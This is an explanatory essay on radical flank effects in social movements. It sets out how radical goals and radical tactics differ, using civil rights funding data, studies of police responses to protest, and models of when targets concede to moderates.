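# Radical goals and radical tactics in the theory of flank effects

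## What is a radical flank effect?

A radical flank effect occurs when the presence of radical groups in a social movement makes its moderate groups more or less successful. Sociologists use the term for many kinds of movements, including the campaigns for civil rights, women's rights and organised labour. A *radical flank* is a group whose goals or tactics people see as more extreme than those of other groups in the movement, and a *moderate faction* is one whose goals and tactics people see as less extreme.

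The effect also requires a reaction from outside the movement. In his 2013 encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Herbert Haines describes an interaction between radicals, moderates and third parties. A third party is anyone outside the movement whose response matters: the public, officials, funders, or the government or company that the movement wants to change.

Suppose a chemical plant is discharging waste into a town's river. A group called the River Association wants the plant to fit a filter, and has spent two years writing to the council and collecting signatures without success. Then some residents form Close the Plant, a group that wants the plant shut down and holds sit-ins at its gates on Monday mornings. The River Association is still sending polite letters asking for a filter. But the council now has two groups to deal with, and a filter begins to look like an easy way to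 end the dispute. The councillors invite the River Association to a meeting, and the plant fits the filter.

It could easily go the other way. A lorry driver breaks an arm at the gates, the local paper writes about "the river protesters" as if they were one group, and the Association's donors stop giving. The councillors, who might have agreed to a filter within the year, now refuse to meet anybody.

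A radical flank effect is *positive* if the moderates do better because the radicals are there, and *negative* if they do worse because the radicals are there. The main difficulty is showing causation. To know that Close the Plant helped, one would have to compare the town with the same town without Close the Plant, which can't be observed. If the council was about to approve the filter anyway, there was no flank effect, even if the timing suggests one. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to what happens to the moderates, and Close the Plant fails in both versions of the story. The political scientist Devashree Gupta later sorted outcomes by what happens to the radicals as well.

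Close the Plant demands more change than the River Association and acts more disruptively. If the same residents had demanded closure by letter and petition, they would have been a *goal-radical flank*, which differs from the moderates in how much change it demands. If they had blocked the gates to demand only a filter, they would have been a *tactic-radical flank*, which differs from the moderates in how it acts. There is no obvious reason for a council to respond to both in the same way, but much of the older research treats them as one thing, a habit that goes back to the case that gave the effect its name.

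### Freeman's flank

The phrase "radical flank" comes from the American political scientist Jo Freeman's *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975). She used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, beside which other feminists could appear respectable. According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary of her argument in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), the flank consisted of the parts of the movement whose goals differed from those of most of its organisations. Freeman thought that lesbian and socialist feminists had increased the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women, partly by pressing for more than the reformers were willing to attempt.

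Some radicals saw much the same division but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Liberal Takeover of Women's Liberation*, an essay in the 1975 anthology *Feminist Revolution*, Hanisch complained that the women with access to the press and to money "do not ask for much" and were leading the movement towards "a few respectable reforms and nothing more". She objected to the same respectability that Freeman counted as a gain for the mainstream. Both were writing about what women should demand, so Freeman's flank was mainly radical in its goals.

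Historians of American labour had described something similar without naming it. By their account, collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist labour organisations began to mobilise in the early twentieth century.

### Haines and the civil rights money

The sociologist Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and made the first systematic study of it in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. He argued that growing radicalism had helped mainstream civil rights organisations and advanced many of the aims of moderate Black leaders. This contradicted a widespread belief that Black militants had provoked a white backlash and so damaged the organisations that were getting results.

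To test this, Haines collected figures for what he called exogenous income, meaning money that civil rights organisations received from outside sources such as individual donors, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. If the moderates' outside income rose as radicals became more prominent, he counted that as a positive effect, and if it fell, as a negative one. Morgan (1990) describes this method in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book.

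He did this for seven organisations over the years 1952 to 1970, and ranked them from moderate to radical:

1. the National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing
2. the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an old organisation with a mass membership
3. the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which fought court cases
4. the Southern Regional Council, a multiracial body that documented segregation
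5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by Martin Luther King Jr.
6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which pioneered the Freedom Rides against segregated buses
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose young organisers led many of the sit-ins

"Moderate" here means moderate in the eyes of people who supported civil rights. Haines stressed that the label is relative, and that white Americans had once thought the NAACP radical. Some still did in August 1966, when a man who described himself as a member of the White Citizens Council, a segregationist organisation, wrote to the Ford Motor Company threatening a boycott of firms that gave money to any civil rights group.

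The moderate organisations' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards. Income for the movement as a whole grew dramatically during the 1960s, but the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income.

The Ford Foundation's grants give an idea of the sums. Ford was then the richest foundation in the world, and according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the share of its domestic programme spending that went to grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% between 1965 and 1970. The Urban League received the most, with $600,000 for a new headquarters and $1.5 million for housing projects in 1966, and just over $4 million a year by 1970. The Legal Defense and Educational Fund received $1 million for legal aid to the poor and $1.15 million for its general work. Ford also gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland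 chapter in 1967, but Ford's staff hoped to steer militant groups towards "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", in the words of an internal paper.

The Ford Foundation's records also provide evidence of motive, which income totals do not. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that as riots spread and Black Power emerged in the later 1960s, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderating forces to temper its extremes. This made the positive radical flank effect almost a matter of policy. Yet Ford had other reasons to spend more. Christopher Edley, its first Black programme officer, had been pressing since 1965 for grants to help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. In 1966 the foundation also gained a president, McGeorge Bundy, who called full equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. Ford would probably have given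 some of the money even without riots or militants.

### How far the figures reach

Morgan points out that 46% of the exogenous income in Haines's data is either estimated or missing. The book explains why in three pages of footnotes. One reason is that SCLC and CORE would not share their complete financial records. This matters more for the claim that donors turned away from the radicals, because CORE is one of the two organisations whose decline supports it. The main claim, which concerns the moderates, is less affected because the records of organisations like the NAACP were much fuller.

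The choice of organisations is also open to question. Haines wrote that the Nation of Islam and the Black Panthers were radical alternatives that made the moderates more acceptable, yet neither is among the seven organisations he studied. Morgan suspects that Haines could find no reliable accounts for them. The data therefore largely leave out the groups that were supposed to be frightening white donors, and readers have to rely on Haines's narrative for their role. J. Craig Jenkins, another sociologist, wrote in an endorsement of the book that Haines had shown a net benefit from radicalism "beyond a doubt". That claim is too strong, because nearly half the figures are estimated or missing.

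Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines, like others, confused short-term gains such as funding and attention with a movement's final success. They counter with the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 randomly sampled American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. Gamson found that less militant organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same general interests.

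Haines also looked at a second outcome, legislation. He pointed to four laws that Congress passed in the middle of the crisis: the Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, and the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965. These met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Haines took them as a sign that officials faced with both moderate and radical demands had chosen the moderate ones. The Panthers could not have influenced that choice, because Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the party only in October 1966. The Nation of Islam is a better candidate. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, thinks that Malcolm X, its best-known spokesman, almost certainly made the civil rights leaders look reasonable to white Americans without intending to. By 1965, after he had left the Nation, Malcolm X intended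 this effect. He said he had gone to Selma, where King was campaigning for voting rights, to make King's job easier, and that if white people saw the alternative, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King".

Dobson gives far more space to a rival explanation for the laws, that the movement won them through its own campaigns and needed no frightening alternative. In the spring of 1963 King's nonviolent marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, many of them schoolchildren, met police dogs and water cannon in front of television cameras. President Kennedy said privately that the pictures made him "sick", and on 11 June he announced a sweeping civil rights bill. But this explanation depends on where one draws the line between moderates and radicals. King's organisation, the SCLC, stood fifth of seven on Haines's scale, and anyone who counts it among the radicals can describe Birmingham as a positive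 flank effect of its tactics on the NAACP, which led the lobbying for the bill in Washington.

### Two kinds of radicalism at once

Even if Haines was right that radicals brought the moderates money and laws, it is still unclear what about the radicals helped. In the later 1960s, the radicalisation he studied consisted mainly of Black Power ideology and riots in American cities. Black Power changed what activists wanted, with many of its supporters rejecting integration, which moderates had pursued for decades, in favour of Black self-determination. The riots, a change in what people did, peaked in 1967, just as Black Power activists were putting their new demands before the public. Yearly donation totals therefore cannot separate donors' responses to the riots from their responses to Black Power.

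Radical goals and radical tactics are a little easier to separate in the early 1960s. CORE and SNCC were then committed to nonviolence and wanted federal civil rights legislation, as the NAACP and SCLC did. They differed in their readiness to fill the jails, so they come close to a flank that was radical only in its tactics. The Nation of Islam wanted Black Americans to live apart from whites and eventually return to Africa, a goal far from any that the civil rights organisations sought. But this case is mixed too, because Malcolm X also mocked nonviolence as cowardice, and a white listener in 1963 might have been reacting to the separatism or to the hint of force. Both flanks were also active in the same years, and the moderates' income was rising throughout.

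Researchers can measure goals and tactics separately in this movement. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, did so with data on 292 national Black organisations, which between them listed 23 distinct goals and 51 kinds of activity. For each year they calculated how varied the goals were, and separately how varied the tactics were, with the formula

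S = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of organisations in category i. The result is the probability that two organisations picked at random fall into different categories. It is 0 if they all share one goal, and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. Greater variety of goals went with more protest, while greater variety of tactics went with a better chance of winning the policies the movement wanted.

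A movement can become more varied without becoming more radical, for instance by adding a scholarship fund. But the finding suggests that goals and tactics can have different consequences even within one movement, and Haines's figures cannot separate them. They don't show whether a donor who gave more to the Urban League in the autumn of 1967 was alarmed by the demand for Black Power or by the fires in Newark and Detroit.

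## What makes a group radical: its goals, its tactics or something else?

The best-known definition of radicalism doesn't separate goals from tactics. In his 2013 encyclopedia entry, Haines defines a group as more radical than others in its movement to the extent that relevant outside audiences see its objectives, rhetoric or tactics as less legitimate. Distinguishing a donor's fear of Black Power from a fear of riots requires a definition that treats goals and tactics separately.

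On this view, a group is radical if outsiders judge it to be. Close the Plant is radical because the councillors and the local paper think it improper to sit down in front of a factory gate. In a town where people did that every month, the same group might seem ordinary. The definition suits the theory because councillors can react only to what they perceive.

But outsiders disagree. The plant's managers may regard closure as an outrage while families downstream regard it as common sense, so researchers have to decide whose view to use. The definition may also be circular. If researchers label a group radical because the public disapproves of it, finding that the public prefers milder groups in the same movement adds little. For a fair test, they have to identify the radical groups before looking at the public's reaction.

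Chenoweth and Schock offer a way to do that. They went through the research on social movements and on civil resistance, meaning unarmed struggle, usually against a government, and found that scholars use three criteria to tell radicals from moderates:

1. **Methods of action.** Nonviolent direct action, such as a sit-in, is more radical than conventional politics, such as lobbying. Violent direct action is more radical than nonviolent direct action.
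2. **Extent of change sought.** Demands for reform are more radical than the status quo. Revolutionary or "maximalist" demands, such as removing a government or seceding from a country, are more radical than demands for reform.
3. **Rhetoric, ideology and likelihood of compromise.** Violent rhetoric is more radical than rhetoric that is not violent, an exclusive ideology more radical than an inclusive one, and an uncompromising stance more radical than a compromising one.

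A researcher can apply most of this in advance by reading a group's manifesto and newspaper reports of what it did. The result may differ from a judgment based on legitimacy. The Scottish National Party wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom, and secession is a maximalist demand by the second criterion. Yet the British government agreed to hold a referendum on it, and in the 2014 vote 45% supported independence, so few Scots can regard the demand as illegitimate. Legitimacy is probably the better guide to how the Scottish public will react. The extent of change is a better guide to what the target stands to lose, since the British government would lose the same territory however respectable independence had become.

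### Goals against tactics

The first two criteria, methods and extent of change, are the easiest to keep apart. Combining them gives four kinds of group:

| | Moderate tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate goals** | Citizens' Climate Lobby, whose volunteers meet members of the US Congress to ask for a fee on carbon | Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways to demand better-insulated homes |
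| **Radical goals** | The Scottish National Party, which seeks independence through elections and a referendum | The Animal Liberation Front, whose activists raid and burn laboratories and farms to end all use of animals |

Insulate Britain is an unusually clear case of a tactic-radical flank. In the autumn of 2021, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by sitting on it. They wanted the government to pay for insulating the country's homes, which governments of both main parties had already subsidised in some form. The Scottish National Party is a goal-radical flank compared with Scots who want only a stronger parliament in Edinburgh.

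### Degrees of radicalism

Both goals and tactics come in degrees, so real groups don't fit neatly into four categories. Tactics range from petitions to unauthorised marches, blockades, broken windows and bombs, and researchers disagree about which ones count as radical. Case (2021), in *Molotov Cocktails to Mass Marches*, criticises quantitative research on violent protest for relying on a false dichotomy between violence and nonviolence.

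Property damage illustrates his complaint. Chenoweth and Schock define nonviolent action as unarmed action, outside the usual political channels, that does not directly threaten or harm the physical well-being of opponents or bystanders. Read literally, that could include burning down an empty laboratory at night, which most newspaper readers would call violent. Hunger strikes are hard to classify for a different reason. They block no roads and endanger only the strikers, but few people would call them a conventional way to lobby. Their demands may also be quite modest. *Protests and persuasion*, an article on how Americans judge nonviolent tactics, mentions, for example, recent hunger strikes over US immigration authorities' treatment of asylum seekers.

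Goals also range from moderate to radical. Animal advocates may ask for larger cages, a ban on cages, an end to factory farming or an end to all use of animals. A group that wants to ban cages is radical compared with one that wants larger cages and moderate compared with one that wants everybody to be vegan.

Positions on both scales also shift over time. In 1961 Gallup found that about six in ten Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders, whom schoolbooks now hold up as models of peaceful protest. The New York Times' *Why Protest Movements Are ‘Civil’ Only in Retrospect* (2020) makes the general point in its title. According to the historians it cites, movements have most often succeeded with tactics somewhere between riots and civility, a range too wide for two categories to describe well.

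Some audiences hardly take tactics into account when they judge a protest. The news report *New study reveals how protest tactics impact public support for Black Lives Matter* describes research in which white conservatives disapproved of a peaceful march as much as of a protest with arson at a police station. White respondents with less racial resentment were more likely to view the disruptive protests negatively than the peaceful march. A Black Lives Matter organiser who chose a quiet march over a blockade would therefore look more moderate to some white Americans but not to others.

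The table leaves out a third scale, rhetoric. Suppose a third group forms in the river town. It wants only a filter and only writes letters, but in them it calls the councillors poisoners, and it refuses even to discuss a cheaper filter. This group is as moderate as the River Association in its goals and tactics, yet the councillors might still think it the most extreme of the three. Chenoweth and Schock put harsh language and refusal to compromise under one heading, but these need not go together either, since people can politely reject every offer.

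There is some evidence that the difference matters to moderates. Chenoweth and Schock cite a 2005 study of the American anti-abortion movement by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger. She found that moderate organisations could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of rigid ones, but had to distance themselves once the extreme organisations used violence, to avoid a negative flank effect. Her study covers only one movement, and the violence in it included murder.

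### Why goals and tactics go together

A radical flank usually has both a radical agenda and radical tactics. To vary the two separately, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had to invent groups for their paper, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

Lack of access partly explains why groups with radical goals turn to radical tactics. A member of Congress will give half an hour to people who want a carbon fee but won't meet a group that wants to abolish private property, so lobbying is of little use to that group. Targets also have more to lose from radical demands. A chemical company can fit a filter and keep operating, but closing the plant would end its business, so people who want closure need to apply more pressure. And someone who considers the state illegitimate has less reason to obey its laws against obstructing the highway.

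Tactics may in turn affect what members believe. The magazine Rice Business describes research by Alessandro Piazza and his colleagues on how protest tactics both convey a message and mark people as members of a group, which makes those who use them more loyal. A student who has spent a night in jail for a cause is likely to feel more attached to the others jailed for it, and perhaps to the larger demands that some of them make. The attachment to larger demands is a guess, but it would help explain how groups that begin with one kind of radicalism acquire the other.

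Radical goals and radical tactics need not go together. A party with a radical goal that needs half the voters to win a referendum has a good reason not to anger them by blocking roads. Some groups with small demands choose drastic methods because the demand would be easy to grant, and they hope the government will give in to end the disruption.

Outsiders may think a group is radical in both its goals and its tactics when it is radical in only one. A driver stuck behind an Insulate Britain protest might reasonably have supposed that people willing to sit down on a motorway wanted something drastic. Views about a cause also affect how people see its methods. *Protests and persuasion* treats Occupy Wall Street, whose supporters camped in a New York park in 2011, and the pro-Trump crowd that entered Congress on 6 January 2021 as using the same tactic, occupation. Many Americans would accept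 that description for only one of them. Partisanship probably plays a part, but they also have other grounds for the distinction, because the crowd at the Capitol injured about 140 police officers.

Whether a group seems radical also depends on who is protesting. Maher, Seguin and Zhang (2024), in *The Racial Limits of Disruption*, describe a dilemma for Black organisations: disruption is powerful, but the public often perceives Black disruptive protest as violent even when it is nonviolent. A Black group could therefore seem radical when another group making the same demand and holding the same sit-in would not.

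The police also have some influence on these perceptions. *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025) uses an original dataset of Black Lives Matter protests, in which police reactions varied widely even between protests with similar messages and tactics. In a survey experiment, people were more likely to describe protesters as violent when the police presence was heavy. Sending forty officers to a vigil may therefore make it look more radical, whatever the participants do.

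### What brings the police out

Police are a useful third party to study because newspapers often report whether they came to a protest and what they did there. Several American studies use the Dynamics of Collective Action dataset. To build it, researchers read every daily issue of the *New York Times* over several decades and recorded each protest's claims, tactics and treatment by the police.

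Earl, Soule and McCarthy (2003), in *Protest under fire?*, examined protests in New York State from 1968 to 1973. Police did not attend most of them, despite the period's reputation for heavy-handed policing. Confrontational tactics predicted police presence better than any other feature of a protest. In 2006, Earl and Soule proposed what they called a "blue" explanation, that police respond mainly to what threatens them as police. They found that revolutionary goals made repression more likely, but less strongly and consistently than threats to order at the protest itself, such as property damage.

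In *Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, or Even Hand?* (2009), Soule and Davenport report that American police were generally less likely to respond aggressively to protests after the 1960s, but that they did so to threatening protests in every period from 1960 to 1990. In this line of research, "threat" has included the size of the crowd, its tactics, violence, radical goals and the number of different goals, so a finding about threat is not necessarily about tactics.

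In *Protesting While Black?*, Davenport, Soule and Armstrong (2011) recorded the tactics used at 15,055 protests from the same three decades. Protesters used violence at 21% of events and damaged property at 10%. At 16%, they took part in riots, attacks and similar actions, which the researchers called extremely confrontational. A milder "confrontational" category covered 71% of events and included ordinary rallies as well as civil disobedience. The researchers also counted how many different tactics protesters used at each event.

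The study did not measure how radical the goals were, although the coders of the dataset had distinguished more than 160 different claims. The closest variable was whether a protest targeted some part of government, as 47% did. This is a poor substitute, because a request to the city council for a bus shelter targets the government, while a call to abolish capitalism may not. In these data, protests aimed at the government were slightly less likely than others to involve violence by demonstrators (a correlation of −0.15).

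The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds double. Violence by demonstrators multiplied the odds of police presence by 4.4, milder confrontational tactics by 3.1, and a government target by 1.4. The presence of Black protesters multiplied them by 1.7, even after Davenport and colleagues accounted for the protesters' actions. The difference in police presence lasted from 1961 to 1982.

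Without a measure of goals, it is hard to say why the difference faded. Davenport and colleagues suggest that the civil rights movement may have succeeded in changing the police, or that Black protesters' claims may have become less threatening to the status quo after the 1960s. They leave the choice to future research on the claims themselves.

A later study does include goals. Reynolds-Stenson (2017), in *Protesting the Police*, analysed 7,463 protests in New York State between 1960 and 1995 and coded radical goals and confrontational tactics as separate yes-or-no variables. She estimated how likely police were to attend, and how likely they were, once there, to make arrests or use force:

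| Type of protest | Police attend | Police intervene once there |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7% | 31% |
| Radical goal, other than opposing police brutality | 9% | 39% |
| Claim against police brutality | 13% | 43% |
| Violence by protesters | 24% | 44% |
| Confrontational tactics | 30% | 60% |

The baseline is a protest with none of the model's yes-or-no features and average values for everything else, such as size. Each of the other rows adds one feature. Confrontational tactics raise the chance that police attend by 23 percentage points, and a radical goal raises it by two. Goals matter more once police have arrived, when a radical goal raises the chance that they intervene by eight points, though confrontational tactics raise it by 29.

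Claims against police brutality nearly double the chance that police attend a protest, while other radical goals add little. A foundation officer or a churchgoer might think it moderate to ask the police to stop beating people, but Reynolds-Stenson argues that police see such protests as a challenge to their own legitimacy. On that reading, the police consider demands aimed at them the most radical. If a larger police presence also makes protesters look violent, a group's goals may make its tactics seem radical.

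These figures come from newspaper reports, and reporters have more reason to mention the police when there is a fight. Reynolds-Stenson studied only New York State because the *New York Times* covers nearby events more fully. That reduces the bias in which events get covered, but not the bias in when reporters mention the police. The figures also measure only how police treat the protesters at an event, not whether a moderate faction elsewhere gained or lost as a result.

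Members of the public may weigh goals more heavily than police do. The American Society of Criminology's *Public Opposes Repressive Policing of Protesters* (2021) summarises a study in which most people opposed repressive policing. Some tactics made people more willing to support it by frightening them. The protesters' goals also affected support, though not always in the same way.

### One label for two things

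We can use Reynolds-Stenson's numbers to work out what happens when a study treats "radical" as a single scale. Suppose a researcher records only whether each protest is radical, counting it as radical if it has either a radical goal or confrontational tactics. For simplicity, we assume that no protest has both.

She first studies a movement in which 80 of the 100 radical protests are blockades for modest demands, and the other 20 are quiet rallies for revolutionary ones. The expected share with police present is

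0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 9% = 25.8%.

Compared with the baseline of 7%, radicalism seems to make police attendance almost four times as likely. A colleague studies another movement in which the proportions are the other way round, and gets

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 9% = 13.2%.

The second researcher reports that radicalism roughly doubles the chance that police attend a protest. His result differs from the first researcher's only because the two movements had different mixes of protests under the label "radical". The police behaved identically in both, but the researchers might attribute the difference to the decade, the city or the mayor. Advice based on their results would also be wrong. A small society that holds quiet rallies for the abolition of private property would read the first study and expect police at one rally in four, when the real figure is about one in eleven.

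Research on flank effects can also confuse radical goals with radical tactics. Freeman's flank was radical mainly in its goals, while the radicals in studies of armed struggle differ from moderates in carrying guns. Chenoweth and Schock suspect that scholars disagree about whether radicals help moderates partly because they have studied different kinds of radicals. They compared only campaigns with maximalist goals, with and without an armed group active at the same time. That kept the goals roughly constant, but it prevented them from studying flanks that were radical in their goals.

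## What makes a flank effect positive or negative?

Researchers may also disagree about flank effects because they measure different results, as Krause and Eiran (2018) point out in *How Human Boundaries Become State Borders*.

A moderate group can gain or lose in at least five ways: in public support, funding, participation, access to officials and the policies it wins. It can gain in one and lose in another. After a month of sit-ins at the plant, the council might agree to meet the River Association for the first time, while attendance at the Association's own meetings falls because residents fear arrest. The flank effect is then positive for access and negative for participation.

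The American riots of the later 1960s may have both brought the Urban League a record year for donations and turned voters towards politicians who promised more policing. Haines credited the riots with helping to raise the moderates' outside income. But Chenoweth and Schock cite a study by Omar Wasow, covering thousands of American counties, in which people living near violent protests voted more heavily Republican. Nonviolent protest had the opposite effect. When violent protests were more frequent, more people also told pollsters that "law and order" was the country's greatest priority.

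*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property as effective for gaining publicity. But in three experiments, these tactics made people less willing to support the cause.

Participation and final success are harder to separate. In Chenoweth and Schock's data, nonviolent campaigns drew about 50,000 participants at their peak when an armed group was active at the same time, compared with about 100,000 when none was, after allowing for the size of the country. Campaigns with an armed group succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those without one, but this difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 106. Larger campaigns succeed more often, so lower turnout may have caused some campaigns to fail. The low turnout may also have come first and led impatient members to take up arms.

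A flank effect can also change from negative to positive over time. The African National Congress (ANC), the main organisation opposing apartheid in South Africa, turned to sabotage in the early 1960s after a decade of boycotts and civil disobedience. The government imprisoned the leaders of its armed wing, and by 1964 civil resistance had stopped. Chenoweth and Schock judge the effect to be strongly negative for the campaign of 1952 to 1961 but weakly positive for the campaign of 1983 to 1994. By the later campaign, white students, church groups and foreign supporters were backing the unarmed opposition, and the ANC's armed attacks were largely symbolic. These verdicts come from yes-or-no judgments about eight possible mechanisms, so they are interpretations rather than measurements.

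### Contrast and assimilation

Radicals can change what people think of the moderates, and they can do so in opposite directions.

In a *contrast effect*, a group looks milder because people judge it beside a more extreme one. Most people in the river town have no fixed scale for how extreme a protest group is. A shopkeeper reads about the sit-in at the gates and then about the River Association's petition. Compared with the sit-in, the petition makes the Association seem milder to her than it did a year ago, although it has done nothing new. She thinks of herself as reasonable, so she identifies more easily with a group that looks reasonable. People tend to support groups they identify with, and she signs the petition. Simpson and colleagues propose this chain, from perception to identification to support, as the explanation for positive effects.

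In an *assimilation effect*, a group looks more extreme because people see it as the same kind of group as an extreme one. A neighbour of the shopkeeper hears about the lorry driver's broken arm and forms a low opinion of "the river protesters". Three weeks later, a volunteer from the Association knocks on his door. He takes her for one of them, assumes she approves of the sit-ins and decides he has nothing in common with her. Simpson and colleagues call this "guilt by association".

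Simpson and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to contrast a radical group with a moderate one when they learn about both at nearly the same time, and that assimilation becomes more likely when more time separates the two encounters. If so, experiments that describe both groups within a few minutes will tend to find contrast. The researchers say this applies to their own experiments.

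Moderates can also separate themselves from radicals by condemning them, while the movement's opponents have reason to blur the difference. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied women in Texas who campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that open conflict within the movement helped, because moderates who publicly distanced themselves from radicals could then appeal to politicians. By contrast, research cited by Grandy and Hiatt (2023) in *The Radical Flank Revisited* found that the British media portrayed moderate and radical animal rights campaigners as equally bad, and the activists became much less effective.

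If assimilation depends on how closely people connect the groups, violence from inside a movement should do more harm than violence from a separate group. Chenoweth and Schock's figures fit this prediction. Campaigns succeeded 41% of the time when an armed wing emerged from within them, 53% when the armed group was separate, and 60% when there was none. But the differences are unreliable and lose statistical significance once the researchers control for other factors.

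The Philippines shows how separation can help. A communist insurgency had been fighting the dictator Ferdinand Marcos since 1969, and a separate, unarmed movement for democracy grew after the murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983. The Catholic Church could support the unarmed movement while criticising the communists. Alarm at the communists probably also made the democrats more acceptable to the Filipino middle class and to the United States, though Marcos used the insurgency to justify repressing everybody. In Burma in 1988, unarmed protesters also shared a country with long-running insurgencies, and the government again used the insurgents as an excuse for repression. But looking moderate is of little use without a third party able and willing to help, and Burma was so isolated that the protesters had few outside supporters to win over.

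Contrast could in principle come from radical goals or radical tactics. A demand for closure makes a filter seem cheap, and a sit-in makes a letter seem polite. In experiments, radical tactics have produced the clearer contrast. Assimilation may be more likely when the groups want the same thing, since a shared demand often leads outsiders to see one movement. If Close the Plant had asked only for a filter, the neighbour would have found it even harder to tell the two groups apart. Radical goals can still harm moderates by raising suspicion about the moderates' motives. The plant's managers could tell the council that the filter is only a first step and that the Association secretly wants closure too.

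### Conceding to the moderates

A target can also give in to moderates because it wants the trouble to stop, even if its opinion of them hasn't improved. Companies and governments usually prefer to concede nothing, but if they have to deal with somebody, moderates ask for less and are easier to negotiate with. Grandy and Hiatt give the example of Staples, an American office-supply chain. The Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against Staples over deforestation in Indonesia, and the company responded by working with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund.

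This only makes sense if the concession actually reduces the trouble. Suppose that a filter costs the plant £2 million and that another year of sit-ins would cost it £5 million in lost output and security. We can write the condition for conceding as

c < d × T

where c is the cost of the concession, T is the cost of the trouble, and d is the share of the trouble that the concession would end. If a filter would satisfy most of the people at the gates, so that d is 80%, the plant spends £2 million to save £4 million. If most of them will settle only for closure and d is 20%, it saves just £1 million, and the managers do better to keep their money.

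Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, make a similar argument about governments facing a mass nonviolent campaign with terrorists on its fringe. The attacks raise the prospect of a wider armed conflict, which gives the government a reason to concede. But it will concede to the moderates only if it expects them to keep their followers from joining the terrorists. The researchers therefore expected governments to concede to campaigns with a clear hierarchy and central leadership.

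They tested this on 109 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, and looked for years in which groups with the same broad aims carried out at least three terrorist attacks. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46% of those years and in 36% of the others. In their full statistical model, the link between terrorism and gains appears only for hierarchical campaigns. Going by the model's coefficients, terrorism would raise an even chance of substantial gains in a given year to 53% for a loosely organised campaign and to 96% for a hierarchical one.

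A jump to 96% is hard to believe, and the model covers only 236 campaign years. Riots showed no such pattern, which Belgioioso and colleagues take as a sign that only organised violence poses a credible threat of escalation. But the pattern was also absent for a broader measure that counts any violent flank, including guerrilla forces, which are organised too.

In Albania, one of their cases, people attacked public buildings and lynched police officers in November 1990. The following month, opponents of the Communist government formed the Democratic Party, which condemned the violence. The country's leader, Ramiz Alia, warned of anarchy, met the new party's leaders, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multi-party elections. This sequence fits the theory, but Communist governments had been falling across Eastern Europe for a year, and Alia would have had good reason to compromise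 even without the lynchings.

Even if the argument is right, moderates have little reason to encourage violence. Belgioioso and colleagues warn that doing so normally hurts a campaign more than it helps, because violence keeps ordinary people away and the violent group may take over.

The target must also be free to concede. Grandy and Hiatt studied campaigns between 1987 and 2019 by environmentalists, fishing and hunting associations, and others to stop American regulators from licensing new hydroelectric plants. Combining radical tactics, such as protests, with moderate ones, such as formal objections, hurt the power companies when regulators had wide discretion over how to apply the law, but helped the companies when regulators had little. Grandy and Hiatt argue that officials with more discretion are more answerable to the public for their decisions. Protests threaten their reputation,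 and a formal objection gives them something they can act on.

In the studies of terrorism and hydropower, radicals and moderates wanted broadly the same thing, so the pressure came from the radicals' tactics. Radical goals can also create pressure. Some employers recognised trade unions to head off workers who demanded to run the factories themselves. But a demand worries a target only if the people making it have some chance of winning, through strikes or votes.

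### Gupta's table and game

Haines judged effects only by what happened to the moderates. In a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements, Gupta considered both groups together, which gives four outcomes:

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | Negative radical flank effect: the movement becomes more radical and drives moderates away |
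| **Radicals lose** | Positive radical flank effect: the target makes mild concessions and the movement becomes more moderate | The whole movement grows weaker |

"Positive" in this table means that the radicals lose. For example, the plant fits a filter, the sit-ins end and nobody talks about closure any more. If Close the Plant's presence helps both groups, the effect is positive by Haines's definition, but in Gupta's terms the whole movement has grown stronger. If both groups lose and the radicals caused the moderates' defeat, the effect is negative by Haines's definition, but Gupta uses "negative" only when the moderates lose and the radicals gain from it.

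Gupta then described how a movement reaches each outcome as a game with two moves. The moderates choose whether to distance themselves clearly from the radicals. The target sees what they have done and chooses whether to make concessions. If it refuses, the result depends on its strength:

| | Target concedes | Strong target refuses | Weak target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderates distance themselves** | Only the moderates gain (positive effect) | Everyone loses | Radicals gain, moderates lose (negative effect) |
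| **Moderates stay close to the radicals** | Everyone gains | Everyone loses | Everyone gains |

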